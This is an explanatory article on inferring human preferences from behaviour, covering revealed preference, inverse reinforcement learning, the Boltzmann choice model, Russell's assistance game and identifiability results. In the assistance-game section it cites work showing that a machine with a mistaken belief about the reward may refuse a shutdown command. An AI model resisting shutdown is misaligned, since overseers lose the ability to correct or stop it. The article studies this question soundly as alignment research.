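# Inferring Human Preferences from Behaviour

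## What it means to read preferences from behaviour

Inferring human preferences from behaviour means using what people do and say to work out what they want. Economists have long done this to predict how people will respond to a price or a tax. Since the late 1990s computer scientists have tried to automate it, first to train robots and later to make AI systems serve the people who use them.

A preference here is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, all things considered. Stuart Russell explains the idea in *Human Compatible* (2019) with two imaginary films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead. You have a preference if, after watching both, you can say which life you would choose or that you don't mind. Nobody can run that test, so an observer has to infer the ranking from the choices people make.

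The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form, revealed preference, in 1938. Economists of his day explained demand by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could measure. Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper with £10 buys four apples and three loaves. She could have bought six apples and two loaves for the same £10, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. Samuelson required only that she not reveal the opposite preference later. She would break this rule if the prices swapped and she paid £14 for the second basket when the first cost £11. If she prefers more food to less, no single ranking of the baskets can explain both purchases.

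On a strict reading of Samuelson, a preference is just a consistent pattern of choice. Anyone who wants a machine to help people needs a looser reading, in which a choice is evidence of how a person ranks the options but may not match that ranking. For example, a shopper who grabs the wrong tin has chosen it without preferring it. Russell takes the looser view but still ties preferences to choices. He assumes that choices depend on preferences, possibly in a very complicated way, and thinks it would probably be meaningless to say someone has a preference that made no difference to any choice, real or hypothetical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the whole approach, traces it from the economists' theory of rational choice into AI and describes it as dominant in both the theory and practice of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

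### Inverse reinforcement learning

Economists and marketers often collect preferences one choice at a time. A car maker offers test subjects different seats and paint colours. An oncologist considering an amputation may want to know how a patient would trade mobility against years of life. In such cases the person can see more or less what each option is worth to her. But most behaviour is a long string of actions that matter mainly for what they lead to. AI researchers describe it with two mathematical objects, a reward function and a policy. A reward function represents preferences by giving a number to each action in each situation. A policy describes what someone does in every situation, or how likely she is to take each action. For a driver, the situation is the stretch of road she is on and the action is her next turn. Her reward function might subtract a point for every minute and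 a few more for a dirt track, and her policy describes what she does at every junction.

In reinforcement learning, a standard technique in AI, a program tries things out and gradually settles on a policy, or way of behaving, that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way and infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Russell came to it in 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one but did not know what fruit flies and cockroaches were optimising. Walking to the supermarket, he noticed how a downhill slope changed his gait, and realised that they had the problem backwards, since they already had the behaviour and needed to find the reward. Economists had worked on the problem earlier under another name, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust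 (2026), treats the two literatures as attempts at one problem.

One reason to infer people's preferences rather than copy their behaviour is that copying breaks down when circumstances change. Pieter Abbeel, a colleague of Russell's, worked on teaching a computer to fly model helicopters through loops and spirals. Replaying an expert pilot's control movements could end in disaster, because no two flights start from quite the same conditions. An algorithm that inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly did better than the pilot, whose reactions were slower. Economists want the reward function for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used them to predict the owners' choices under tax rates with little precedent in Denmark. Copying can also go wrong morally. Russell imagines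 an official who takes bribes because his salary won't put his children through university. A system that copied him would take bribes too, whereas one that inferred his preferences would learn that he badly wants his children to have an education, and could look for another way to help.

### The Boltzmann rule

The inference is usually Bayesian. The observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each, and shifts belief towards the candidates that make it more likely. In one of Russell's examples, a traveller called Harriet accepts the window seat an airline gives her without checking whether an aisle seat is free. She would be unlikely to do that if she strongly preferred aisle seats, so the observer thinks it more likely that she is indifferent or prefers the window.

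The middle step needs a model of the planner, meaning whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy, errors and biases included. The simplest planner always picks the best option. It is also useless in practice, since a single slip by Harriet would then rule out her true preferences for good. Researchers mostly use a softer rule, which they borrowed from physics:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), with the sum running over every available option b.

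Researchers call a person Boltzmann-rational if the probability P(a) that she chooses option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Here U(a) is how much the option is worth to her, including whatever it leads to, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When two options differ in value by 1, she chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). This is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and it approaches 100% as β grows. Mistakes also become rarer as the gap in value grows, so she makes plenty of small mistakes and very few large ones. At β = 1, for example, she chooses the better option over 99% of the time when the gap is 5.

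An observer can also use the model in reverse, to infer Harriet's preference from her choice. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that she values a window seat 1 more than an aisle seat or 1 less, and she takes the window. The observer should then be 73% sure that she prefers windows if β is 1, and 95% sure if β is 3. Three window choices in a row at β = 1 also justify 95% confidence, so three choices by a careless chooser are as strong evidence as one by a careful chooser. How much the observer can conclude from Harriet's behaviour therefore depends on the value of β they assume for her.

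Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, but she knows things the observer doesn't, such as that she has a headache or that a friend is on the other bus. If those hidden influences follow one particular random distribution, her choices look exactly like Boltzmann noise. An observer can't tell the two explanations apart by counting her choices, but they call for opposite kinds of help. A good assistant would correct the 27% of cases in which she takes the apparently worse option if they were mistakes, but would leave them alone if she had reasons the observer couldn't see.

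### Russell's three principles and the assistance game

Russell wants inference of this kind at the centre of AI. Engineers normally build a machine to optimise a fixed objective and then write the objective in. He thinks this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly. He offers three principles in its place, intended as a guide for researchers and not as laws for a machine to obey:

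1. The machine's only goal is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever the machine learns about people's preferences comes, in the end, from their behaviour.

Behaviour here includes inaction, commands, requests, permissions and even the objects and institutions that people have made (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*).

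The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. A human and a machine share the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The machine holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as the two of them act. This fixes two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is that the machine can adopt the person's reward as its own. A machine that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help her get coffee, not to seek coffee for itself, and in the game it is rewarded when she gets it. The second is that plain IRL treats the person as if she were acting alone, while the game allows her to teach. A surgeon with a trainee, for example, explains each step and points out mistakes to avoid, which she would have no reason to do if she were only operating on the patient.

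Russell's smallest example shows how much this changes the inference. Harriet values a paperclip and a staple at amounts that add up to $1, but the machine has no information about the split. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But if the machine responds to two staples by making 90 more, the total is worth 92 × $0.55 = $50.60, while one of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth $51. So she makes one of each. The two options are equally good when a paperclip is worth 44.6 cents, because 92 staples are then worth $51. By symmetry the other threshold is 55.4 cents, and she makes one of each whenever a paperclip's value is between the two. An observer using plain IRL would conclude that she values the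 two items exactly equally, because only then would she make one of each for herself. In the game, the machine correctly infers only that the two values are close, and making 50 of each is the right response.

Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it could book Harriet a hotel whose value to her might be anything from −40 to +60, all equally likely. Booking immediately is worth +10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 40% chance that she refuses, for a value of 0, and a 60% chance that she agrees, for an average of +30, which makes +18 overall. This calculation assumes that Harriet judges correctly and that the machine's uncertainty is well founded. In his summary of the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a machine with a mistaken belief about the reward may no longer obey a command to shut down. Russell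 compares the rational human in these proofs to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineering textbook, and adds that the assumption is probably much less realistic for humans.

### What Google learned from drivers

Plain IRL already works at very large scale in at least one application. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Google team inferred travellers' route preferences from the trips they took. The team modelled the road network as about 200 million situations and used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for checking. The largest reward function had 360 million adjustable numbers, including one for each stretch of road. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of IRL.

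The team counted a suggested route as a match only if it was exactly the route the person took from start to finish. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. The learned reward function reached 49.6%, which the team reports as a relative gain of 15.9%. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1%, but that figure covers a smaller set of cities because the team had no worldwide two-wheeler data.

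These are good results, but they measure how well the system predicts behaviour, and a system can predict behaviour well while misdescribing what people prefer. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes an example from Nottingham. Google's map marked a road as private because of a large gate, so the system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate almost never closes, and drivers went straight through. The learning algorithm corrected for this by placing a large positive reward on the gated stretch. The reward made up for the map error and gave drivers a better route, but it wrongly implies that they like that stretch of road for its own sake. Barnes and colleagues accept that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences. Their trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so many of the drivers presumably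 saw one of Google's own suggestions when they chose a route.

### Russell's list of difficulties

A driver with a known destination is one of the easiest cases for inferring preferences, because the map lists her options and the trip is short. Even so, many different reward functions would fit the same trips. In other settings, people also make systematic mistakes. Russell remarks that a machine that took a losing chess player for perfectly rational might conclude that he wanted to lose. Shah expects a full model of how preferences produce behaviour to be extremely hard to get right. He allows that the model may not have to be right if a machine that remains uncertain lets people correct it as they go, but he is not convinced that this is enough.

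His summary of the book lists four further difficulties. First, people leave much of their meaning unspoken. Someone who asks for a coffee assumes one is sold nearby at a reasonable price, and does not want a machine to walk hundreds of miles for it. Second, nearly everything a person does is a small part of a plan within a larger plan, far removed from what she ultimately wants, and she never considers most of the alternatives. Third, the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it may disagree about how good it was, so a machine that serves one may fail the other. Fourth, preferences change over time, so it is unclear whether to act on the ones a person has today or the ones she will predictably have later. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change, could perhaps settle this last question, but by Russell's third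 principle a machine would have to learn those from behaviour too.

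## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

An observer could know exactly how often someone makes each choice in every situation and still not know what she wants. If she is perfectly rational, her choices depend on both what she enjoys now and what she expects to follow, and they do not show how much each contributes. Watching her in different circumstances can often settle this. If she makes mistakes, the problem is worse, because any odd choice could come from an odd preference or from an error. More observation will not show which unless the observer assumes something about her errors.

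### A rational person

Suppose Nora either goes to bed early or stays up watching television each evening. She wakes rested after an early night and tired after a late one. She goes to bed early on 73% of evenings, whether she is rested or tired that day. Assume for now that she is perfectly rational, so that on the other 27% she has a reason the observer can't see, such as a good film. If her choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the 73% means that an early night is worth 1 unit more to her than a late one.

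That 1 is a difference in long-run value, which counts the evening itself and everything it leads to. Rawat and Rust show that choice frequencies fix differences of this kind and nothing more. If Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, then for any two actions a and b

ln [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)].

The observer can count what is on the left side of the equation. The right side contains only the gap between two values, so the values might be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. A more serious problem is that the equation doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the evening and how much from the morning after, so Nora may care about feeling rested, or she may just like going to bed.

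Her late nights help the observer because they show how close the two options are in value to her. If she went to bed early every night, the observer would learn only that she preferred to. Even that conclusion assumes she has a preference, since Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every possible behaviour is optimal for a person who values all outcomes equally.

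There is an exact recipe for the alternatives. Start with any reward function r, pick any number h(s) for each situation, and define

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′|s,a) − h(s), with the sum running over every situation s′ that might come next.

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, and γ is the discount factor, which measures how much tomorrow counts compared with today. A person with reward r′ behaves exactly like a person with reward r, because the added terms cancel over time. When Nora leaves situation s for s′, r′ subtracts h(s) and adds γh(s′). The next day it subtracts h(s′), which counts as γh(s′) today, so the two cancel. Over a lifetime, only the subtraction for her starting situation remains, and nothing she does can change that. Computer scientists call this potential-based reward shaping, and they use it to speed up a program's training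 without changing which policy is best.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a Boltzmann-style chooser in a given environment, the recipe produces every alternative. An observer can assign any long-run value to each situation, and exactly one reward function will then yield both those values and the observed behaviour. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The frequencies in each situation add up to 100%, so the observer has only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n unknowns. Nora's case has four rewards and two facts, which leaves two unknowns. One is harmless, since adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing she would ever do, and the other is how much she values being rested.

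For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose Nora gets 10 from a rested day, 0 from a tired one, 8 from an evening's television and 0 from an early night. By going to bed early, she gives up 8 tonight and gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 tomorrow, a net gain of 1. Now set h to 10 for being rested and 0 for being tired. On a rested day, the reward for going to bed early changes from 10 to 10 + 9 − 10 = 9, and the reward for television from 18 to 18 + 0 − 10 = 8. On a tired day, the reward for going to bed early changes from 0 to 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, and the reward for television stays at 8. With these new rewards, Nora does not care whether she is rested and likes an early night slightly more than television, but she still goes to bed early on the same 73% of evenings. If h were 20 for being rested, she would dislike being rested but love going to bed early.

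The accounts predict different behaviour when her circumstances change. Suppose she takes a job that starts at noon, so she can sleep in and wakes rested no matter when she goes to bed.

| Account of Nora | Rested day | Early night | Evening's television | Early nights, old job | Early nights, new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values rest | 10 | 0 | 8 | 73% | 0.03% |
| Indifferent to rest | 0 | 9 | 8 | 73% | 73% |
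| Dislikes rest | −10 | 18 | 8 | 73% | over 99.9% |

If Nora values rest, she now gets it without giving anything up and watches television almost every night. If she never cared about it, nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate a person need not worry whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones. The difference does matter to someone who wants to help Nora, because a better mattress would please her if she values rest, waste money if she is indifferent to it and annoy her if she dislikes it.

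The three accounts still agree on some predictions. Suppose television gets more expensive, so that an evening of it is worth 1 less to her, but early and late nights affect her mornings as before. All three accounts then predict that she will go to bed early on 88% of evenings. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of "what if" questions have a single answer even when the behaviour fits more than one reward function. The accounts can disagree when an action starts to have different consequences.

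### Two remedies and what they cost

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation, which Rawat and Rust call the anchor action. This assumption supplies one fact per situation, exactly as many as are missing, so the observer can work out all the other rewards.

The assumption can seem reasonable and still lead to badly wrong predictions. Suppose an economist assumes that an evening's television gives Nora a reward of 8 whether she starts it rested or tired. The reward on a rested evening includes whatever she gets from being rested, so the assumption leaves only the reward function in which she is indifferent to rest. If she does value rest, the economist's model still fits her old evenings perfectly, but it predicts 73% early nights in the new job when the truth is 0.03%. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor has this effect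 even when the model fits perfectly.

Some settings offer a more natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe research by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read fiction in instalments and often have to pay for the next one. Readers can always stop, so the researchers set the reward for stopping, and for everything after it, at zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to later ones, and predict the effect of different pricing schemes. They concluded that a publisher would do better to charge for the most gripping episodes and leave the weaker ones free. Setting the reward for stopping at zero is believable if readers who leave all have something similar to do instead, but less so if the ones who leave are those with better things to do.

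The other remedy is to watch the person in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward function up to a constant if the environments differ enough, meaning that no recipe of the h kind, apart from adding a constant, fits both at once. Nora's two jobs meet this condition. In the new job her bedtime has no effect on the next day, so her choices depend only on how she values the evenings themselves. If she goes to bed early on 0.03% of evenings there, she values television 8 more than an early night. In the old job the early night was 1 ahead overall, so the rested morning must have added 9, and dividing by 0.9 gives 10 for a rested day. Watching her for a month at her sister's house would have added no information, because late nights make her just as tired there as at home.

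Changing the discount factor can help identify preferences, as changing the environment can, because two people who want the same things but differ in patience will weigh later consequences differently. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact conditions under which observing two such people is enough to identify their preferences. Amin and Singh find that an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a small number of well-chosen ones to remove the ambiguity.

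All of this requires that the person wants the same things in each environment. A new job might change how much Nora enjoys her evenings, and an observer who missed that would attribute the change in her behaviour to the value of sleep. The observer also has to know her discount factor and what she believes about the effects of her choices. Researchers usually assume that these beliefs are correct.

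The amount of data also limits what an observer can infer. Cao and colleagues note that if the two environments are too alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can become large errors in the reward. Nora's case shows that very different environments can also cause problems. Television beats an early night by 8 in her new job, so she will almost certainly watch it every night for the first two weeks. But if it won by only 3, there would still be an even chance of her doing so. An observer who inferred 3 would put the value of a rested day at about 4.4 instead of 10. These are ordinary measurement problems, though, and longer observation or a better choice of environment would reduce them.

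### A person who makes mistakes

So far Nora has had a good reason for every late night. Many people in her position would say they had meant to go to bed but watched another episode anyway. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about a person without assuming in advance how rational she is.

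Nora is modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into her policy π. The observer sees only π and has to find a pair of p and R such that p(R) = π. To keep things simple, suppose that Nora always does the same thing in the same situation and that the observer knows her policy completely. In this example, she stays up every night, and the observer also knows what she would do in any other job, house or time zone.

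Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy π. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. For example, Nora might want above all to be asleep by nine, but have a planner that makes her stay up regardless. Her behaviour would fit just as well if she wanted to be a champion swimmer or to go bankrupt. Watching her in more environments does not help, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them and every reward function still fits.

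Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be. In terms of probability, how likely Nora's behaviour is under a given reward function depends on how likely each planner is, and we cannot infer those probabilities from her behaviour.

Three pairs matter especially for what follows, because they are so easy to construct. Each of them accounts for every late night.

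- **The rational planner.** Nora always does what gives her the most reward at that moment, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else. She stays up because staying up is exactly what she wants.
- **The indifferent planner.** Nora wants nothing at all. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner makes her stay up anyway.
- **The anti-rational planner.** Nora always does what gives her the least reward, and her reward function gives −1 to whatever she in fact does. She hates every minute of it.

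Her friends would reject all three accounts and say that she wants to be rested, enjoys television, and has trouble stopping. The anti-rational account is similar to theirs on the late nights, since it also implies that she would be better off in bed. But it implies that she hates her friends and her breakfast as well, so a machine that acted on it would take both away.

Ignorance of this kind is costly for a machine that has to act. Regret is the value a person loses when the machine does something other than what would be best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy π the machine follows, there is some reward function R for which

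regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

A machine might have to decide whether to switch off Nora's television at ten, when either outcome could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it chooses an outcome worth −1 when the other was worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum possible. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, half the maximum, and no other policy can guarantee less. This bound covers only the worst case, so it does not imply that a machine would usually do this badly. But without information about the planner, there are no grounds for calling the worst case unlikely.

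### Why simpler explanations do not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. This would favour the sensible account of Nora only if the strange ones were more complicated, and the main argument of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that they are not.

They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. In the simplest pair that fits Nora's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives her policy. A few more lines of code can then turn that policy into any of the three strange pairs. To get the indifferent planner, for instance, the code only has to say "always output this policy" and add a reward of zero. So none of the three can be more than a few lines longer than the simplest pair.

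The sensible account can be altered in a similar way. If we reverse the sign of every reward, Nora wants to be exhausted. If we also reverse the planner, it aims for the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. A program that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the sensible account to the reversed one.

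The last step is to argue that the sensible account is considerably longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify what counts as a mistake, and how large the mistake is, in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to state how strong the effect was for each product, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The strange accounts need no such detail, because Nora either never makes a mistake, as in the rational and indifferent accounts, or makes the same one at every step, as in the anti-rational account.

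This last step is much weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann label its conclusion a conjecture. The sensible account is complicated, but that does not show that a simpler one exists. Nora's behaviour comes from a human brain, so every account of it will be complicated. If her brain contains something like wants and planning, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might work by describing them, and the strange accounts would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. A slight difference can matter, because in the standard version of Occam's razor each extra bit of program halves an account's starting probability. An account 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. But this argument does not count against the reversed account, which need not be any longer.

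The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the single character 0 and every other account is millions of characters long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, like reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. Real programming languages fit this description, but it doesn't specify how short the programs must be. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published its reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) with the paper. One reviewer expected the central claim to hold but complained that an earlier draft put no limit on the constants involved and did not justify its assumption that information about biases is complex. The reviewer found the authors' reply on the second point convincing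 and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the paper was about human irrationality but contained no data from humans.

Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to do better. One could also count how long a program takes to run, but the indifferent account runs as fast as Nora's policy itself. The rational account looks slow because its planner has to check every possible action against the policy before picking one, but a small change to the code makes it and the third account nearly as fast. One could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. That would exclude all three accounts but allow a mixture that explains Nora's weekdays with the indifferent planner and her weekends with the rational one.

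Two accounts of a person can make the same predictions and still lead a machine to do very different things for her. This is how preferences differ from physics, where some readers will suspect that the same argument applies. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty space plus one law that lists everything that ever happens, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. Armstrong answers a version of this objection in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Whether a physicist believes in the angels makes no difference, because the predictions are the same. A comment below the post gives an everyday case in which the choice of account does matter. A machine might decide that people drink coffee because of a weakness and would rather not, or that they avoid heroin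 by mistake, since those who try it act as if they want more.

### Learning how someone plans

If the planner is missing, perhaps a machine could learn it from data instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They begin with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that assumes only random error can't tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A machine that assumes the wrong bias could do worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that he can do it again.

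Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out many strange planners but not the reversed one, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome is also consistent. So they also assume either that the person comes fairly close to getting what she wants, or that the machine already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the machine learns how she plans from the tasks with known rewards, then assumes she plans the same way in the rest to work out their rewards.

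They tested the idea on simulated people who moved around a grid of squares, some good and some bad. Some of these people gave in to small rewards on the way to bigger ones, some misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the learned planner was a neural network that could only approximate good planning, and this inaccuracy hurt the inferences far more than learning helped them. Even with some rewards known, the machine did better with an exact planner that was slightly wrong about the person.

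That loss reflects the neural networks of 2019, and modern ones might well reduce it. A better network would still need the extra assumptions. Someone has to decide that Nora was trying to win last week's pub quiz before a machine can use her answers to learn how she plans. The machine must also assume that she approaches bedtime the same way, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

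Once the observer knows how a person plans, her mistakes can help reveal her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could reach either of two prizes only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns more from her than from the rational person.

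One could also look inside the person instead of only watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want the money, and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and have decided from his manner that he has the winning cards and would enjoy taking her money. In that hand the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the part of the program labelled "probability of winning" really represents that, and a human brain has no labels. In practice people would watch Alice in other hands, for instance when she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong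 and Mindermann agree that this would work, but only because people already make many assumptions about each other.

### What people assume about each other

Nora's friends can easily see that she stays up against her own wishes, and most people who knew her would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to people as well as machines, so her friends cannot have worked this out from her behaviour alone. They must share some assumptions about what people usually want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a machine will need some too. They hope a small set will be enough and that the rest can be learned from data.

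A few uncontroversial assumptions rule out the most dangerous mistakes a machine could make about Nora. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random excludes the anti-rational planner, and assuming that they want something excludes the indifferent one. If Nora says on most mornings that she should have gone to bed, assuming that people usually mean such remarks suggests that she cares about being rested.

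Nora may say she should have gone to bed only because people are supposed to say that, so her saying it does not settle how much she cares about sleep. Perhaps her late nights are the one part of the day she has to herself, and giving them up would be the mistake. People judge such cases differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's reports of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions. People tend to overlook their own biases too, so Nora may not be the best judge of hers.

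Even the assumptions people share are hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging other people's mistakes to social skills, which feel simple to those who have them but are very hard to program. A machine could instead learn from examples of people judging each other, so nobody would have to write the rules. It would still need to assume that those judgements are evidence of what the person being judged wants, and to decide whose to follow when they conflict. Armstrong has since suggested using people's preferences about their own preferences for part of this work. Any assumptions a machine uses will be only roughly right, and Skalse and Abate ask whether a roughly right model of a person is enough to infer roughly what she wants.

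## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

An observer can have the wrong model of a person and still correctly infer what that person wants. Random slips do little harm because they average out as the observer sees more of the person's choices. But if a bias pushes the person the same way every time, more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

### Random and systematic errors

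Suppose Nora often has to choose between a film tonight, which is worth 10 to her, and a concert tomorrow, which is worth 15. She is impatient in a way that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. If she has to wait D days for something of value V, then at the moment of choice it counts as only

V / (1 + kD),

where k measures how impatient she is. Let k be 1 per day. Tonight's film counts as 10 and tomorrow's concert as 15/2 = 7.5, so she leans towards the film. When she books ahead, and the choice is between a film in ten days and a concert in eleven, the film counts as 10/11 = 0.91 and the concert as 15/12 = 1.25. Now she leans towards the concert. If she books it and somebody offers her the film ten days later, she will want to switch.

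Most research on IRL assumes exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting shrinks a reward by the same factor γ. Under this assumption, Nora would not change her mind. Tonight she would compare 10 with 15γ. Booking ten days ahead would multiply both numbers by γ¹⁰, so she would prefer the same option. Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

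Suppose an observer knows that the film is worth 10 to Nora and wants to work out what the concert is worth. The observer uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and ignores the delay. Nora's choices do contain exactly this kind of random noise, and when the film is tonight she takes it 92% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, that rate implies that the film is worth 2.5 more than the concert, so the observer concludes that the concert is worth 7.5, when its true value is 15. The estimate stays at 7.5 as the observer sees more choices, while its margin of error shrinks from about 0.7 after 100 choices to 0.07 after 10,000.

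The observer's error comes from the delay, which counts against the concert every time. The 8% of evenings on which Nora goes to the concert don't add to the error, since they only help the observer estimate how close the two options are. If the observer saw only bookings made in advance, the error would be different. Nora picks the concert in 58% of those, so the observer would value it at 10.3, which gets the ranking right but makes the gap 0.3 instead of 5. With equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the observer would value the concert at 9.3 and predict that she takes the film 67% of the time for both kinds, which is wrong in each case.

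Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the Boltzmann model is robust to when data are unlimited. If the observer has only β wrong, the inferred reward function still ranks every possible policy correctly. A weaker guarantee covers many more cases: the inferred reward function at least identifies the best actions if, in every situation, the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often, whatever her pattern of mistakes. An observer who assumes that people never make mistakes gets no such guarantee for any kind of error. Nora doesn't meet even the weaker guarantee's condition when the film is tonight, because she most often chooses the option worth less to her.

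### Inferring biases together with preferences

One remedy is to model the person's bias and infer it along with their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for imaginary people choosing where to eat. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A rational person would not do this. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to another branch of the same shop that was slightly closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

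Hyperbolic discounting explains her route if she is also naive, expecting her later self to weigh the options as she does now. Suppose k is 1 per step, so that a reward's value is divided by one plus its distance in steps, and she starts ten steps from the doughnuts and eleven from the cafe. She sets off for the cafe, so the meal's value divided by 12 must exceed the doughnuts' value divided by 11, which makes the meal worth at least 1.09 times as much. At the shop door she gives in, so the doughnuts must be worth more than half as much as the meal. We can therefore infer from one walk that the meal is worth between 1.09 and 2 times as much to her as the doughnuts. If a rational person had walked straight to the cafe, we could have inferred only that the meal was worth more to them.

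Her neighbour Beth has similar tastes and the same impatience, but she predicts her own weakness, which economists call being sophisticated. She therefore takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumed random error would have to attribute her detour to noise or a liking for walks.

The program that Evans and colleagues wrote is not given k. It considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, and whether the person is rational, naive or sophisticated, then calculates how likely each combination is, given the route. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as a slip. The program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if it started with a low probability of large random errors. A figure only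 slightly above even seems reasonable with three meals as evidence.

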